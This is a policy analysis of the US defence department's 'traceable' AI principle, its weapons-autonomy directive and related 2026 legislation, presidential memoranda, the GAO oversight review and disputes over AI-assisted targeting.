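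Lawyers who review a weapon mainly ask whether forces can use it lawfully in the conditions it is meant for. They can answer this from test results even if the model is opaque, as long as the model and the conditions stay the same. The legal review therefore depends heavily on the directive's rules on retesting and monitoring.

### The gap over decision-support systems

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which leaves out most decision-support systems, the software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who then decides. The testing rules cover a program inside a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator, but generally not a program at headquarters that does the same for a hundred weapons.

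Suppose software proposes 100 targets in an hour and one officer approves them all, spending an average of 36 seconds on each. Under the department's weapons rules, the missiles then fired count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review because a person selected every target, even though the officer may have added very little judgment.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the department had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the 2026 war in Iran. He thought it almost impossible to understand how such AI reaches a decision, whereas conventional planning involves many specialists, which builds in checks. NOTUS relayed reports that Anthropic's Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. US forces also struck a girls' school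 that they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If that was the cause, better records of the data would have been more useful than an account of any model's reasoning.

The AI principles, including "traceable," apply to decision-support systems, but the clause containing "explainable" does not. The department's strongest wording on explanation is therefore in a rule that does not cover many of the systems where the case for giving reasons is strongest, such as a program that ranks people as threats when nobody can check the ranking independently.

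The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would close much of this gap. It would have the department write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including systems for planning operations and developing targets.

### Attempts to rewrite the standard

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it, and does not require anyone to be able to explain the system. The department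 could therefore drop the directive's "explainable" clause and still comply with the memorandum.

The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The January 2023 text is the latest public version. The department must by law tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but it need not tell the public.

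The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own defence bill on 10 June. It keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what this judgment would involve, but it does require weapons to have certain features, including human supervision, a way to stop an attack and adequate monitoring data for the people in control. The committee's bill largely follows one by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would require the department to categorise each autonomous weapon or AI capability by the level of human judgment it needs (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). That would keep the flexibility the US defended in 2016 while requiring a specific decision for each system.

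The Senate bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to move towards debating it failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed, and that senators tried again on 27 July. On 22 October, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the year's defence act.

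A separate House bill from July would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This check would not depend on understanding the AI. Intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons would also need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so oversight alone would satisfy that requirement.

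The Senate bill is closer to "traceable" because, according to Liang's summary, it would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic. The "traceable" principle calls for records of how people built a system and what data they used, which can be complete before the weapon fires. The bill's records would instead cover target selection, so an investigator could check what the weapon had detected when it selected a particular truck.

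How much more this would demand depends on what "logic" means. If it means the software version and the rules in force, the requirement is for a detailed log, and engineers could meet it for a neural network by saving the model and its inputs so that they can rerun the case. If it means the reason for each choice, Congress would be requiring an explanation of individual outputs, which the "traceable" principle does not clearly require. Even then, the explanation would be recorded for investigators, and the commander might not see it until after the strike.

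## Has the department kept to the principle?

The best public evidence is a review that GAO published on 14 October 2026, after a Senate report on the fiscal 2025 defence bill had called for one. It covers Responsible AI as a whole, so only parts of it concern "traceable". Those parts suggest that the department set up much of what the principle requires but then gave it too few staff and too little attention.

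GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). They were the five military services, three agencies that work on intelligence and weapons threats, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and that the real total was probably higher, so the ten projects are less than 3 per cent of the total. GAO warned against generalising from them. The officials answered the survey between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so it predates the department's January 2026 AI strategy and the war in Iran.

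| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten components had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities, such as reviews | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | Four officials said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
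| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some, four had not |

Carelessness may not explain why the four projects lacked matching requirements. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Still, if a project's requirements don't include datasheets or logs, the contractor may not have to supply them, and some of that information is hard to recover later.

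The Air Force gave GAO the answer most relevant to the "traceable" principle. It said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics, which are largely what the principle says others must be able to audit. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on its classified systems.

Contracts could help with the Air Force's problem. But GAO found in April 2026 that the department's policies did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, such as which terms on data rights or testing had worked. An office that negotiates good access to a vendor's records may therefore never share the wording with other offices.

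### Staff and coordination

A 2023 memo authorised ten positions for the department's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Oliverio (2026) also reported that three of the ten positions were filled, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

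The Responsible AI Working Council, which is supposed to coordinate the work across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others did. The council has met since, but it has no charter, and GAO thought it "at risk of lapsing again".

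As of April 2026, almost four years after the department issued the Pathway, 29 of its 64 tasks were incomplete. This is a crude measure, since the tasks differ greatly in size and the result of a finished task may go unused.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, but NPR confirmed that the department had done neither by 22 October. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. One of these was to set a timeline for fully defining and identifying its AI workforce, and GAO had received no progress report on it by September 2025. Until the department settles who its AI workers are, it will also struggle to identify the "relevant personnel" who must have an appropriate understanding.

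### Who has been in charge

Part of the explanation may be that the responsible office keeps changing. In 2022, CDAO replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had been set up in 2018. CDAO at first reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but in August 2025 the department moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. CDAO kept the lead on AI policy, including the ethical principles, while the services and agencies did most of the work of applying them.

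On 13 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not change any rule about AI. Existing programmes were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

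The August 2025 move probably matters more. Five months later, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the same under secretary to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The official above the office that oversees the AI principles is now also responsible for removing policies that slow AI down. One person can do both jobs well, but someone who thinks a documentation rule is worth the delay no longer has a separate route to the Deputy Secretary.

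### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth created the board in an AI strategy memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The military was to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. His list of "blockers" to eliminate included obstacles in contracting, security approvals, and testing and certification.

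A section titled "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" changed what the term covers. Until then, Responsible AI had been the programme for carrying out the five principles. Hegseth now told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". AI companies use these policies to forbid certain uses of their products. Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

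In a speech that month, Hegseth said responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and lawfully (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). His definition does not mention records or anyone's understanding of the system. Truthfulness is also hard to measure in military work. A technology executive quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities".

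Parts of the strategy help traceability. Hegseth ordered every component to deliver catalogues of its data, and told programme managers to obtain enough documentation for another company to connect to a system without the original contractor's help. The catalogues and the documentation are both useful to an auditor. But the documentation concerns a system's interfaces, and a vendor could supply all of it without disclosing what data it trained the model on.

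The 30-day target adds to the difficulty. If an office replaces a model every few months, each new version needs new error rates, a new list of known weaknesses and new training material for operators. The work is possible in 30 days if the vendor cooperates and the testers are ready, so the seven vacancies in the Responsible AI Division are more damaging.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a conflict with Anthropic. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, write that the company refused to drop two contract limits, on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance threatened Americans' liberties. The department held that the law should set the limits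 on military use and that suppliers should not add their own. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. Anthropic challenged the designation in court and on 13 October asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny. Neither disputed limit concerned explanations or records, so a victory for either side would not change the "traceable" principle.

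### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, set four standards for the AI that these agencies adopt and defined each one.

| Standard | Definition, in substance | What could show that a system meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Tests in those conditions |
| Robust | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Tests in a wider range of conditions |
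| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Tests of whether it follows changed objectives |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and outcomes and correct it | Monitoring records and a working means of intervention |

Neither "traceable" nor "explainable" is among them. A neural network that nobody can interpret could meet all four. Controllability is closest to "traceable", because monitoring usually produces records of what the system did, but those records need not include its training data or design.

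Two other provisions of the memorandum do help. One requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise, a vendor could change a model without changing its version name, and a log that records the version could be useless. The other provision orders a curriculum to teach "relevant personnel" about AI's capabilities and limitations. That is close to the 2020 principle's requirement of an appropriate understanding, though the curriculum could cover AI in general and leave out the particular system an operator uses.

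### Are the 2020 principles still in force?

The principles appear to remain in effect. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor Trump's memorandum mentions or repeals them. The memorandum rescinds a separate document, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, and its associated guidance. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles, and the current directive on autonomy in weapons still makes consistency with them a condition of approval. A Department of the Air Force web page still presented the Pathway and its ethical principles in March.

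The principles are in a weaker position than they were, however. Hegseth told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, which gives officials a reason to rewrite the documents that put the principles into practice. He also announced, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", although "equitable" is formally still the second of the five principles. He has not attacked "traceable" in that way. The more likely danger is that officials will keep the principle formally but stop working on it.

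### The strikes on Iran

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions shaped by AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets while leaving people less time to intervene. The strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February, had made the subject urgent. But the witnesses were warning of a risk, and their warning does not establish how forces chose any particular target.

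Much less is known about AI's part in those strikes than the debate might suggest. The account of Claude's role comes from press reports, and the view that planners relied heavily on targeting software comes from an outside analyst. There appears to be no public finding that a program proposed targeting the girls' school that US forces struck, or that an officer approved the strike without checking it. Outdated data reportedly caused the strike, and it could have misled planners even if they had used no AI.

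To settle the matter, an investigator would need at least the following:

- the target database's entry for the building, with the date and source of each fact in it;
- the name and version of any software that ranked or recommended the target;
- what that software displayed, including any confidence score;
- what the analysts checked, and how long they had;
- who approved the strike.

None of this appears to be public, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the decision. That alone does not breach the "traceable" principle, which requires records that others can audit but does not require the department to publish them. The department may hold a complete set of classified records, or very few records at all. A congressional committee or an inspector general with the right clearances could find out which, and would learn more about compliance from that one case than from a survey in which officials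 describe their own projects.

### Safeguards, speed and the chain of command

Critics think the administration is discarding safeguards. Defense One (2026) counted responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the January strategy was meant to remove. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Biden's memorandum came with a framework prohibiting some uses of AI and setting minimum risk practices for others, while Trump's has no equivalent. EPIC is right about the text, but the memorandum also orders a classified annex and a new governance policy within 90 days.

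The administration replies that the old rules also did harm. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called Biden's memorandum an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Hegseth complained of committee cycles "measured in months and years". The argument about delay is serious. If a program that detects incoming drones waits eight months for approval, soldiers spend those months with something worse, and some may die as a result. Nobody holds an inquiry into such deaths, so a cautious official is likely to give them too little weight.

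The administration has not shown that the work behind "traceable" caused such delays. The strategy gives no figures for how long reviews delayed any tool. The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets took only hours to fill in, and officials in the GAO survey said that more access to Responsible AI expertise would help them. Security approvals and contracting are more plausible causes of long delays, and the department could speed those up without changing what records it keeps.

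Some observers doubt that the June memorandum was a retreat. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, grouped it with an executive order on AI security as signs of a more cautious stance. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive under Biden, found "more continuity than change" in the policy itself. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

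The administration argues that accountability belongs to the chain of command, which runs from voters through the president to the person who fires the weapon. Commanders answer for their use of AI as they answer for everything else. This has advantages over a review board, because commanders have the authority to stop using a bad system and face punishment if they break the law. Horowitz agreed that keeping humans responsible is the right approach, but asked whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out.

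The memorandum supports the case less fully than the administration suggests. It makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for "these obligations", and the obligations listed just before that sentence are to avoid censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and to respect civil liberties and privacy. The list does not mention the choice of targets. Military law covers targeting separately, but a chain of command does not by itself give a commander the information she needs to judge a program's recommendation.

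It also helps to know who is in the chain. Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, is the department's main AI platform for command and for combining intelligence. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that officials declined in November 2026 to confirm who directs the programme. By then, the Super Intelligence Office had removed every name from its leadership page except those of its head and his deputy.
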